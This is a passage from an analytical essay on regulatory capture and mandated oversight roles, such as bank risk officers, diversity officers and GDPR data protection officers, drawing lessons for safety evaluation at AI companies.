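Kwak's theory is plausible but difficult to test. Most of the experiments involved strangers playing games for small sums, and regulators usually have several reasons for a decision. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a post about the research, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that the data barely exist, since nobody records how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

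Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure the identity part of the theory with an anonymous survey of 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. Respondents rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, and those who identified with it more performed somewhat worse, but both links were weak. Six extra years in the industry were associated with about 0.18 standard deviations more identification, and one standard deviation more identification was associated with 0.17 standard deviations lower performance.

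Even that second figure depends on the statistical model. The plain correlation between identifying with the industry and performance was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The stronger link appeared once Veltrop and de Haan also accounted for how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. This adjustment is defensible, because many supervisors identified with both, and the benefits of identifying with the profession could have hidden the harm from identifying with the industry. A bigger problem is that supervisors guessed how their boss would rate them on tasks such as completing their duties, which doesn't show whether they went easy on banks. The survey is therefore better evidence that former bankers keep some loyalty to banking than that this loyalty weakens supervision.

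### Who joins and who stays

A team can become friendlier to a company because of who applies to join it, even if no one on the team changes their mind. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, where applicants probably already care about protecting the environment. Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so people who wanted to do that had little reason to become bank regulators.

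AI safety jobs attract people who fear what the technology could do, but probably few who think the company shouldn't be building frontier models at all. Applicants may therefore be very worried about AI in general but unusually trusting of the company. Managers then choose among them, and may prefer someone "pragmatic" or "collaborative". These qualities can help an evaluator, who needs engineers to answer her questions, but managers can also use the words to screen out people who argue.

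Departures may matter even more than hiring. In an invented example, half of a 20-person evaluation team is sceptical of the company's safety claims. Each year 30% of the sceptics and 10% of the others leave, and the company replaces them with equal numbers of sceptics and non-sceptics. After five years about a third of the team is sceptical, and the share eventually settles at a quarter.

This kind of selection would affect Ruth's work mainly through the people around her. A colleague who always insisted on rerunning crashed tests left in the spring, and her replacement doesn't raise the subject. Ruth now has to think of the objection herself and make it alone, so she is less likely to notice the problem and less likely to report it. The colleague who left was also the person most likely to ask, after the meeting, what the executives had done about the crashes.

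The Dutch survey can't separate selection from gradual change, because each supervisor answered only once. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotating staff would help, because they treat length of service at the agency as unrelated to identification with the industry. In their regression, though, longer-serving supervisors identified with the industry slightly more. This could mean that supervisors grow closer to banks over time, or that the ones who never felt close to them leave.

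### Turning a duty into a procedure

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a process that could weaken a check even if every reviewer stayed independent. American civil rights law bans discrimination at work but leaves employers to decide how to prevent it. Employers responded with grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that people inside companies, and later judges, came to treat these structures as signs that the employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what it requires.

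Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal rulings from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of structures such as grievance procedures without examining whether they worked. Some of this correlation may have innocent explanations. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention the grievance procedure to support the ruling, and some employers with good procedures may have discriminated less.

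Symbolic compliance means creating offices and policies that look like compliance without changing what the firm does. It can arise without a cynical plan, because a company's lawyers have to turn a vague duty into something staff can carry out and a regulator can check, and a completed form satisfies both needs. The judges Edelman studied chose to treat a structure as a sign of compliance. The European code's safe harbour makes symbolic compliance especially tempting because it writes a similar inference into the rules.

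Ruth's company promises in its published framework that "the evaluation team will complete its assessment before release". On the release committee's checklist, this becomes a box marked "assessment complete". Ruth's report exists, so someone ticks the box. The committee could have ticked it even if she had described the crashes on the first page, because the box requires only that she write a report, not that the company act on it. The procedure has weakened the company's response to her findings without affecting her judgment. A regulator who checks later will find that the company kept its promise.

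The same procedure could also give Ruth some power. If the company can't release the model until she marks her assessment complete, she can refuse until she has rerun the tests. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, Albiston (2019) argues that Edelman's work leaves open when symbolic structures might become effective. A company may create a post for show and fill it with someone who takes it seriously. Studies that measure the effects of compliance offices are a better guide than the theory to how often that happens.

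### Why a reviewer might hold out

Ruth's sense of herself as a professional might protect her. In the Dutch survey, identifying with the financial sector was linked to worse performance only among supervisors who identified weakly with their own profession. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that agencies should strengthen that professional identity through training and professional groups instead of trying to keep supervisors away from bankers. The result rests on the same doubtful measure of performance. Bank supervision was also already an established profession with its own institutions, while evaluating AI models is a much newer job.

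Ruth's fear of AI could also push against the company's interests. It wouldn't necessarily make her more accurate, since the buyers' agents in Pittsburgh were as far off as the sellers' agents, in the other direction. But opposing biases can offset each other. The average of the two sides' private valuations was about $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, close to the professors' $14 million. This may be partly luck, since there was only one company and one panel of experts. The result still supports one of Kwak's suggestions, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Kwak also cites an experiment in which asking plaintiffs and defendants to list the weaknesses in their own cases eliminated the bias on both sides. Ruth could try this in an afternoon by writing down every reason the six crashes might have been successful attacks.

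A reviewer's reputation among researchers elsewhere also gives her a reason to resist. If specialists at other organisations will read her results, she has reason to fear looking careless to them as well as looking difficult to her colleagues. This works only for what outsiders can see. They won't know to ask about six crashed runs if the published report gives only the final score.

Reviewers may also agree with their colleagues because they know more. Kwak accepts that close relationships help regulators get information. Over lunch, an engineer might tell Ruth that the software crashes whenever the computer runs short of memory, which has nothing to do with the model. Or she might learn that it crashes when an attack gets unusually far. The first would be a good reason to relax and the second a good reason to delay the release, and an outsider might hear neither. Good information should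 therefore make insiders more worried in some cases and less in others, whereas capture should mostly make them less worried.

Two case studies support Carpenter and Moss's warning about diagnosing capture too readily. *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (Heims, 2023) examined why regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx and did not restrict it more tightly. It found elements of cultural capture, the revolving door and information overload, but none amounted to strong capture, and industry influence alone could not explain the decisions. *The limits of regulatory capture* (Heims, 2025) reached a similar view of British regulators' slow response to the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, which blind spots and concern for the agency's own reputation could also explain. Evidence that a mechanism was at work therefore doesn't show that it decided the outcome. Ruth, for example, might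 have skipped the reruns simply because she had three weeks and four other models to test.

### What each account predicts

The explanations call for different remedies. Rotating evaluators between teams would weaken personal ties but wouldn't change who applies for the job. Protection from dismissal would help an evaluator who is afraid to report a problem, but not one who has persuaded herself not to look for one. The explanations also predict different findings in other industries.

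| Account | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a side | People who help to make or defend a product judge it more kindly than others who see the same evidence, and rewards for accuracy do little to correct them | Rewards or penalties remove most of the gap |
| Cultural capture | Reviewers become more lenient as they spend time with the people they review, even when their pay and careers don't depend on the verdict, and most of all when the evidence is ambiguous | Familiar reviewers are as tough as strangers |
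| Selection | A team's verdicts change when people join or leave, while each person's standards stay about the same | The same people become more lenient over time |
| Symbolic compliance | After a new rule, firms add offices and policies, regulators accept these as proof, and conduct hardly changes | Conduct improves in firms that added the offices only because they had to |
| Professional identity | Reviewers with strong ties to a profession outside the firm report more problems | Professional ties make no difference, or the profession shares the industry's outlook |
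| Better information | Insiders are more accurate than outsiders and sometimes more alarmed | Insiders' mistakes mostly favour the firm |

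## Did required compliance and risk officers change what firms did?

In July 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act and the rules that followed it required large banks to create a board committee to oversee risk, and the largest also had to appoint a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. Some banks already had both, so researchers could compare them with the banks that the law forced to change, and see what happened to the banks' risks as well as their organisation. Researchers can't yet make this kind of comparison for AI companies.

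### What the American mandate did

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 publicly traded banks from 2005 to 2015. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets were required to have a risk committee that had an independent chair, included a risk expert and met every quarter. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

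For their main comparison, Balasubramanyan and colleagues split the 52 banks above the lower threshold into 38 that already had a committee when the law passed and 14 that didn't. They measured risk mainly by volatility, or how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Both groups faced the same stress tests and other new rules, so a difference between them should mostly reflect the committee. Volatility fell in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further at the 14 banks that had to add a committee. The researchers also compared banks just above $10 billion with banks just below it and found no jump in risk at that threshold.

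At banks that had to appoint a risk officer, volatility rose relative to the other banks, by about 23% of its typical level. But this group contained only four banks, and the result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Banks that already had an officer or a committee had become riskier than the rest during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterwards. That could make the new officers look harmful even if they weren't, and it could also hide a small benefit of the new committees.

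With so few banks, the study can't rule out a moderate effect. It also tested only formal roles, because the researchers could check whether a committee had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not whether its members understood risk or whether the committee listened to the officer. A later version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), again found no evidence that either role reduced risk. The average number of times banks used the word "risk" in their company filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. It didn't rise significantly more at the banks that had to change, so the increase seems to have been industry-wide.

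### Why forced committees may have done so little

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) suggest that the law requiring risk committees mostly affected banks that had little use for one. Before the crisis, banks with risk committees tended to be larger and more complex, with less capital to absorb losses. If a bank mainly lends to households and small firms, it can follow its loans through ordinary accounts, which an audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) also needs someone to check its forecasts of what might go wrong.

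Using data from 2003 to 2018, Stulz and colleagues separated large banks that set up a committee before 2010 from those that did so later, when the law required it:

| | Committee set up before 2010 | Committee set up in 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a committee | Smaller losses on the worst days, but more volatility and lower returns | No clear change |
| More risk expertise on the committee | Fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken | Higher loan losses and higher profits |

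Expertise appeared to have a large effect. If half of a voluntary committee's members were experts, bad loans were lower by 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of about 0.5%. However, anyone with an MBA counted as an expert. The voluntary committees also didn't obviously help during the financial crisis. Of 61 large banks in 2006, the 24 with a risk committee were no safer than the others in 2007 and 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters, who studied committees that financial firms formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and judged their effect largely symbolic.

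Another possible explanation for the forced committees' poor results is that chief executives who disliked being challenged resisted having a committee, then made sure the one the law required was weak. Stulz and colleagues found limited support for this. Banks where more of the directors had joined under the current chief executive were less likely to have a committee in 2006, but only in the analysis with the most controls.

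The two explanations have opposite implications for AI. If the banks that were forced to set up committees had no use for them, a mandate might achieve more at an AI company than it did at a mid-sized bank, because frontier developers are complex and their accounts reveal almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous. If managers made the committees ineffective, there is little reason to expect AI executives to behave better.

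In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 19 financial firms, 14 of them banks. None of the chairs wanted to return responsibility for risk to the audit committee. Nearly all said that their main contact was the chief risk officer, whom they could call without going through the chief executive. Stulz and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees were actively monitoring management. That may be right, although few chairs would tell a researcher that their committee simply approved whatever management proposed. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum), the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7 for how often their committee disagreed with management about risk policy. This could mean that managers fixed most problems before the meeting or that the committees rarely pushed.

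The chairs also said that their committees spent more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for the next inspection or dealing with the last one. Some of that work presumably made the banks safer, but Stulz and colleagues conclude that the required tasks left less time for monitoring. A law that creates a safety role can similarly leave the people in it less time to evaluate safety, because they have to spend that time demonstrating compliance.

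### Stronger risk functions and lower losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how much power risk staff had at 72 large American banks. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether she was an executive, whether she was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

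By 2008 all 72 banks had someone whom Ellul and Yerramilli counted as a chief risk officer, up from 40% of the banks in their sample in 1994. Their broad definition could include a chief credit or compliance officer responsible for the whole bank. Yet in 2009 fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. Since every bank had filled the post by then, differences in the index reflected the officer's standing and the committee's quality.

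Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical model. For a typical bank, this is a modest improvement, from an average fall of 4.7% on those days to about 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this difference faded once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for the banks' size.

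Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and take fewer risks, which could explain the link even if the officers had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with its own past, which removes any difference between banks that stays the same over time. But a bank could still become more cautious and strengthen its risk function in the same year. They therefore predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. Changes at other banks should be unrelated to a bank's own shift toward caution. Stronger risk functions were still associated with lower tail risk.

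This works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is doubtful. Banks of similar size share markets and regulators, and a 1999 law had just given them new freedom to expand into other businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves say that cause and coincidence are very hard to separate here. They also found that banks that lost the most in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did, which makes coincidence more plausible. Some banks seem to have a lasting appetite for risk that a painful loss doesn't change, and a law requiring them to have a risk officer may not change it either.

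### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that the performance of bank shares from July 2007 to December 2008 differed sharply depending on whom the risk officer reported to. The reporting-line comparison covered 85 mostly larger American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. Shares in banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors did about 24 percentage points better than those of otherwise similar banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, they did about 28 points worse. Across a wider sample of 372 banks, it made no clear difference whether the risk officer sat on the executive board, the bank's top management team.

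The results are also based on very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks in either group could change the result a lot. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them. But they found no good way to account for hidden differences between banks, and a bank that lets its risk officer bypass the chief executive is probably unusual in other ways. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is unreliable.

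Their figures for committees are a warning about minimum standards. In the same group of 85 banks, merely having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, while each additional meeting a year was associated with better ones. The ratio of the two estimates implies that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one. The average committee met about four times, which is also the minimum that Dodd-Frank later set. Frequent meetings may reflect a serious committee more than they cause good results. If so, forcing an idle committee to meet more often would achieve little.

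Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis and, in some analyses, did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A director who is independent of management can still want the same things. The White House Accord's independent board committee could have this problem, because shareholders in an AI company may want a launch as much as its executives do.

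### Risk officers who favoured more risk

A risk officer might even make a bank less cautious. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new and largely untested derivatives that banks bought before the financial crisis. The data covered 1995 to 2010 and, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the 157 largest American banks.

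Pernell and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the officers brought their own professional agenda, which was to earn the highest possible return for a given amount of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explained that risk officers came to see a bank's safety cushion as a "margin for error" that did not benefit shareholders. Derivatives could bring the bank's risk up to the permitted limit. The second reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to do something risky. Once the bank had a specialist in charge of risk, other managers may have become less careful.

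A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the appointment could come before the growth in trading without causing it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Pernell's. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, which is unfair to at least some of the officers.

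The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a risk officer and how many derivatives it then held. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much standing the officer had and how far the bank's shares fell on bad days. A bank could expand into derivatives, hire a risk officer to manage them, and lose less than a rival whose officer had little influence. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, strong risk functions were associated with lower tail risk with or without controls for derivatives trading, so a strong officer may help even at a bank that trades heavily.

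Still, seniority helps only if the officer uses it to reduce risk. At an AI company, the comparable danger is a safety team that sees its job as getting each model released with the fewest safeguards the company's framework allows. Promoting the head of that team would make it better at keeping safeguards to that minimum. An officer with little real power who tries to reduce risk could do more for the public than a powerful one who thinks the company should take as much risk as it is allowed.

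### Making someone responsible for fair employment

The strongest evidence that a named, accountable role can work comes from research on employment discrimination. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to examine which programmes led employers to put more white women, Black women and Black men into management.

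Employers had tried three approaches. The first made particular people responsible for progress on diversity, by appointing diversity staff, setting up a committee or writing an affirmative action plan with goals. The second aimed to reduce managers' bias by training them or evaluating them on diversity. The third used mentoring and networks to help employees who might otherwise have been isolated.

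Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains. Mentoring and networks had modest effects, and training and evaluations did the least. Kalev and colleagues also found that the other programmes worked better at employers that had made someone responsible, plausibly because departments can easily ignore a recruitment scheme that nobody oversees. Someone whose job is to make it work will notice and ask questions, and managers who expect those questions may take more care over whom they promote. Committee members from different departments can also explain a plan to their own colleagues.

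Employers chose these programmes themselves, so the study faces the same difficulty as the research on banks. Three decades of data allow researchers to compare a workplace before and after a change, which controls for features of the workplace that stay the same. It doesn't control for the arrival of a new chief executive who appoints a diversity officer and would have promoted more women anyway. But such a chief executive might just as easily have paid for training, and training did little. This makes employers' commitment alone a weaker explanation, unless committed employers mostly chose officers and half-hearted ones mostly chose training.

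Firms with federal contracts in Kalev and colleagues' study had to take affirmative action, and they typically made a manager responsible for complying. Some programmes worked better at these firms than elsewhere. These results suggest that an office created under legal pressure doesn't have to be an empty gesture, though Edelman's research on symbolic compliance shows how it can become one.

A diversity officer may achieve more than a bank's required risk committee partly because her results were easier to count. The government collected figures on who worked in management, so she could show a department head that his department's numbers hadn't changed in five years. A risk committee's success is harder to see because less risk isn't always better for a bank. Banks make money by taking risks, and Stulz and colleagues point out that a board with good oversight might sensibly decide to take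 more. If a bank's volatility stays flat, the committee may have done nothing, or it may have stopped some foolish risks while the bank took on some sensible ones. The bank studies therefore show that required roles didn't make banks visibly safer, but they don't show that the roles were useless.

### Rank, access and the power to stop a deal

The case for seniority is reasonable but far from proven. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and colleagues on mortgage lenders. Borrowers defaulted less often at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the pay of the five best-paid executives. Pay is probably a sign of influence in these studies, and a law can't create influence by setting a salary. Ellul and Yerramilli also left shares and options out of the pay they used to measure the risk officer's standing, so their results don't support the idea that giving an AI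 company's head of safety more stock would strengthen her position.

Common sense and evidence from Aebi and colleagues' small sample of banks give some support for letting risk officers report to the board, but access can't make up for bad information. When JPMorgan Chase suffered a large trading loss in 2012, it had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* reports that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told senators that the London investment operation behind the loss had misinformed senior management. Management had then passed the wrong information on to the committee. The London operation also had its own chief risk officer. A head of safety who briefs an AI company's board every week could likewise mislead it by passing on bad information.

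None of these bank studies measured the authority to stop a transaction, which may be the power that matters most at an AI company. Risk committees don't normally have this authority. The chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed said they approved the limits and left management to work within them. Limits can act as a veto in advance, and *Risk governance*, a study of American banks, found that banks performed better when their boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. The thresholds in AI companies' frameworks have a similar purpose. But limits work as a veto only if somebody can enforce them, and the risk officers in Pernell's study were skilled at going right up to them.

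### How far a bank resembles an AI company

A bank's risk officer and an AI company's head of safety both try to foresee rare disasters using measurements that specialists dispute. Stulz and colleagues note that risk managers, unlike accountants, have no common rulebook for their figures. People who test AI models largely lack one too. Risk officers and heads of safety also work among colleagues who earn more when the firm takes a risk and nothing goes wrong.

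Banks and AI companies differ in who bears the losses when things go wrong. A bank's shareholders lose money if it fails, so even selfish ones have some reason to want a competent risk officer. That incentive doesn't always restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher tail risk at the very largest banks, which may have expected the government to rescue them. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company, so its board has less reason than a bank's to create a strong safety role voluntarily. That strengthens the case for a mandate, but it also gives the company more to gain by weakening the role after the law creates it.

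A bank's risk officer watches thousands of loans and trades and can trim a few each day. An evaluator at a frontier AI developer may face only a handful of major releases a year, and she can't take back a model once the company has published its weights, the numbers that make it run. Reducing losses on an average bad day by half a percentage point is worthwhile at a bank, but it is very little evidence of whether a safety officer could stop the one release that mattered. The power to delay a launch therefore probably deserves more weight at an AI company than the bank research gives it.

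Supervision is another difference. American regulators inspect banks regularly and read the minutes of their risk committees, yet the required committees did not visibly reduce risk. An AI regulator that can see only that a company has filled a post has little reason to think the company is safer for it.

The employment research suggests that it would be more useful to measure how companies respond to their safety staff's warnings. An AI company can't count the catastrophes its head of safety has prevented, but it could record how many serious problems her team reported, how many it fixed before release, and how often it postponed a launch to fix them. The FRONTIER Act would create a partial record of this kind for problems that outside verifiers report, but no rule yet requires one for warnings from a company's own staff.

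## Do required roles grow into a profession with its own standards?

A chief risk officer who objects to a deal has to rely mostly on her own standing in the bank. A doctor or lawyer who refuses an employer's request can add that her profession's rules forbid it, that colleagues elsewhere would refuse too, and that she could lose her licence if she agreed. She can probably also find another job. If a mandate creates enough safety roles, the people in them might develop shared standards, training and job prospects, which would help them resist their employers.

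Privacy officers are a good test because the European Union requires so many organisations to have one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, calls them data protection officers. Their job is to check how their own employer uses personal data. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered one, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators.

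### What the law promises the officer

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) set out who needs a data protection officer and how employers must treat her. Public bodies need one, and so do companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. She can be an employee or an outside contractor, but she must have expert knowledge. She advises the organisation, checks whether it complies with the law and is the regulator's point of contact.

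Article 38 of the GDPR protects the data protection officer's independence. The organisation must involve her in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and must give her the resources and access she needs. It can't instruct her on how to do her job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management. She can have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

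These protections are much firmer than those in the European AI code, where independence for risk staff and freedom from retaliation are only examples of a healthy culture. The GDPR protects the officer's ability to detect and report problems, but it leaves management to decide whether to act.

### When the employer wants her gone

The ban on dismissing an officer for doing her job gives limited protection, because employers can usually give another reason. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the dismissal of a woman who became head of legal affairs at a German company in January 2018 and its data protection officer in February. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would outsource both functions. German law went further than the GDPR by allowing a company to dismiss its officer only for just cause. The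 German courts decided a reorganisation didn't qualify, and the company appealed.

The CJEU ruled that countries may add this kind of protection. It also made clear that the GDPR itself forbids dismissal only for reasons connected with the officer's tasks and doesn't govern the rest of her employment. In a country without a rule like Germany's, an employer may well be able to dismiss her by citing a reorganisation, unless a court examines whether that was the real reason.

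A Brussels court ruled against an employer that could not prove it had dismissed its data protection officer for reasons unrelated to the role, according to Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*. The officer received three months' salary, which was all the officer had asked for, but a large company could easily pay that to remove a critic.

The most recent ruling left the gap open by allowing countries to let employers dismiss a data protection officer without just cause, provided the reason isn't the officer's work. The EFTA Court, which interprets European law for Liechtenstein, Norway and Iceland, gave this advice in December 2025 in *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025). The university had dismissed its officer because it considered his second job as a researcher incompatible with the role, according to ECER's *E-5/25* (2025), a Dutch government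 summary. Poland's privacy regulator, UODO, responded in *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026) by asking for specific protections in Polish law, because the GDPR's wording raises so many doubts in practice.

The CJEU has been clearer about conflicts of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as officer at the request of the regional privacy regulator. The court said that officers can't have another role in which they determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because they would then be reviewing their own decisions. It left the German judges to decide whether chairing the works council was such a role. It also said that job protection must not keep officers in their posts if a conflict of interest means they are no longer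 independent. A similar rule at an AI company would stop someone from designing a model's safeguards and then judging whether they were good enough.

### How the promises worked out

In 2023, 25 regulators investigated whether organisations followed these rules, mostly by questionnaire. The EDPB took averages and medians of the results across countries, so Malta's results count as much as Spain's.

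Fewer than half of the officers (46%) worked full time, and about a third served several organisations. A lack of resources seemed to be a bigger problem for public bodies. In regulators' surveys of only private companies, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in surveys of only public bodies. Several regulators also worried that outside contractors had taken on too many clients to serve each properly.

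Conflicting duties were common. About a third of respondents said the officer drafted or carried out the organisation's privacy risk assessments, although she is supposed to advise on them and check that others have done them correctly. About 17% said she helped decide how to use personal data, which is close to what the CJEU ruled out. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said she was part of the highest level of management.

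About 14% said that officers received instructions on how to do their job, which the GDPR forbids, and 17% said nobody expected the officer to report to top management. Among officers with a budget, only 47% controlled it, and one regulator warned that an officer might hesitate to criticise an employer who could cut her funds. Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, ranging from none to 4.35% depending on the country.

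These figures probably flatter the employers, since organisations sent in 15,108 of the 17,490 replies. Only about one in eight of the officers whom regulators contacted directly answered. Those who did were less positive than the organisations:

| Average share of respondents | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |
| Officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
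| Organisation consults the officer every time | 28% | 21% |

The two columns mostly cover different countries, because only two regulators surveyed both groups, so national differences may explain some of the gap.

The officers also seem to have been better able to give advice than to follow it up. In the median country, 97% of respondents said the officer advised on the law, but only 70% said she monitored how risk assessments were carried out. When organisations rejected her advice, only 36% always recorded why. That record would be one of the few ways a regulator could find out whether the officer made any difference.

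In its January 2024 press release, the EDPB called the results encouraging but admitted that too many officers still lacked the means or independence to do their job. Both judgments seem fair. The mandate produced a large group of officers, most of whom have some access to management and can usually get managers to listen. Almost half had at least six years' experience in the role. Their influence is harder to measure with a questionnaire, and the two leading field studies disagree about it.

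### Privacy officers at the top

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that executives at seven American companies left privacy to mid-level managers, who dealt with problems as they came up. Less than two decades later, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) report in *Privacy in Europe*, many large American companies had a chief privacy officer, often among their senior executives. Congress had passed no general privacy law, and no general rule required companies to have such an officer.

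They explain this partly by the law's vagueness. Executives who couldn't tell what the rules required had to trust a specialist, which gave the specialist room to set the agenda. One officer's bosses said they wanted a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means". Officers spent about half their time with outsiders such as regulators, campaigners and other privacy officers, then told their companies what those people would expect. They also placed trained staff in product teams. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed 300 more in other parts of the company.

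Bamberger and Mulligan conducted more than 60 interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012, most lasting about two hours. They also read internal documents and talked to some managers and engineers. But they chose privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders, and they say the results don't describe companies in general. A privacy officer known for running an excellent programme is also unlikely to tell a researcher that the engineers ignore it.

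The researchers were fairly close to the profession. Intel and a Nokia research grant helped fund the project, alongside public and charitable money. Mulligan later told an audience of privacy professionals that earlier debates had overlooked something crucial: "They missed you." The profession's main association counts a recording of that talk towards its members' continuing education, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain from the findings, though they don't make the findings wrong.

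### Privacy in the product teams

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) used ethnographic methods to study how engineers and other product designers thought about privacy, and how lawyers wrote privacy notices for their clients. He found that privacy was a narrow concern that barely affected design. He concluded that chief privacy officers can set policy but can't by themselves make it part of a company's routine.

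His book *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews with tech employees and internal documents, is harsher about the privacy staff. It describes companies that steered them towards assessments, policies and other paperwork, which let the companies show compliance while they kept collecting data. This is Edelman's symbolic compliance, except that many of the people doing the paperwork believed they were protecting users.

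Both accounts can be true, even of the same company. A chief privacy officer may brief the board, win a bigger budget and write a strict policy, while an engineer three levels down sees that policy as a form to fill in before launch. Bamberger and Mulligan mainly studied whether company leaders listened to privacy officers, which, in the terms used for AI evaluators, is mostly evidence about reporting. Waldman studied what happened to the product, which is mostly evidence about action.

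Waldman (2018) also presents his work as building on Bamberger and Mulligan's, writing in the acknowledgements, "I stand on their shoulders." They disagree mainly about how typical each picture is. Neither study can settle that, because Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the best programmes and Waldman's participants weren't a random sample either. A better study would choose companies at random, list the changes that privacy staff had asked for, and check how many reached the product.

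Waldman's evidence probably deserves more weight in judging a mandate, because a law applies to ordinary companies as well as admired ones and is meant to change products. Bamberger and Mulligan are more useful for explaining why some privacy officers became so much more influential than others.

### Why some officers gained influence

A legal mandate alone can't explain how much power privacy officers have. In a later phase of the project, which covered five countries and almost 100 interviews, Mulligan and Bamberger found that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. German law already required many companies to appoint one, while American law generally didn't. Spain and France implemented the same European privacy directive as Germany, but their officers had less influence. The rules in those two countries focused on registering and reporting data, so regulators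 held the expertise and companies had less reason to develop their own.

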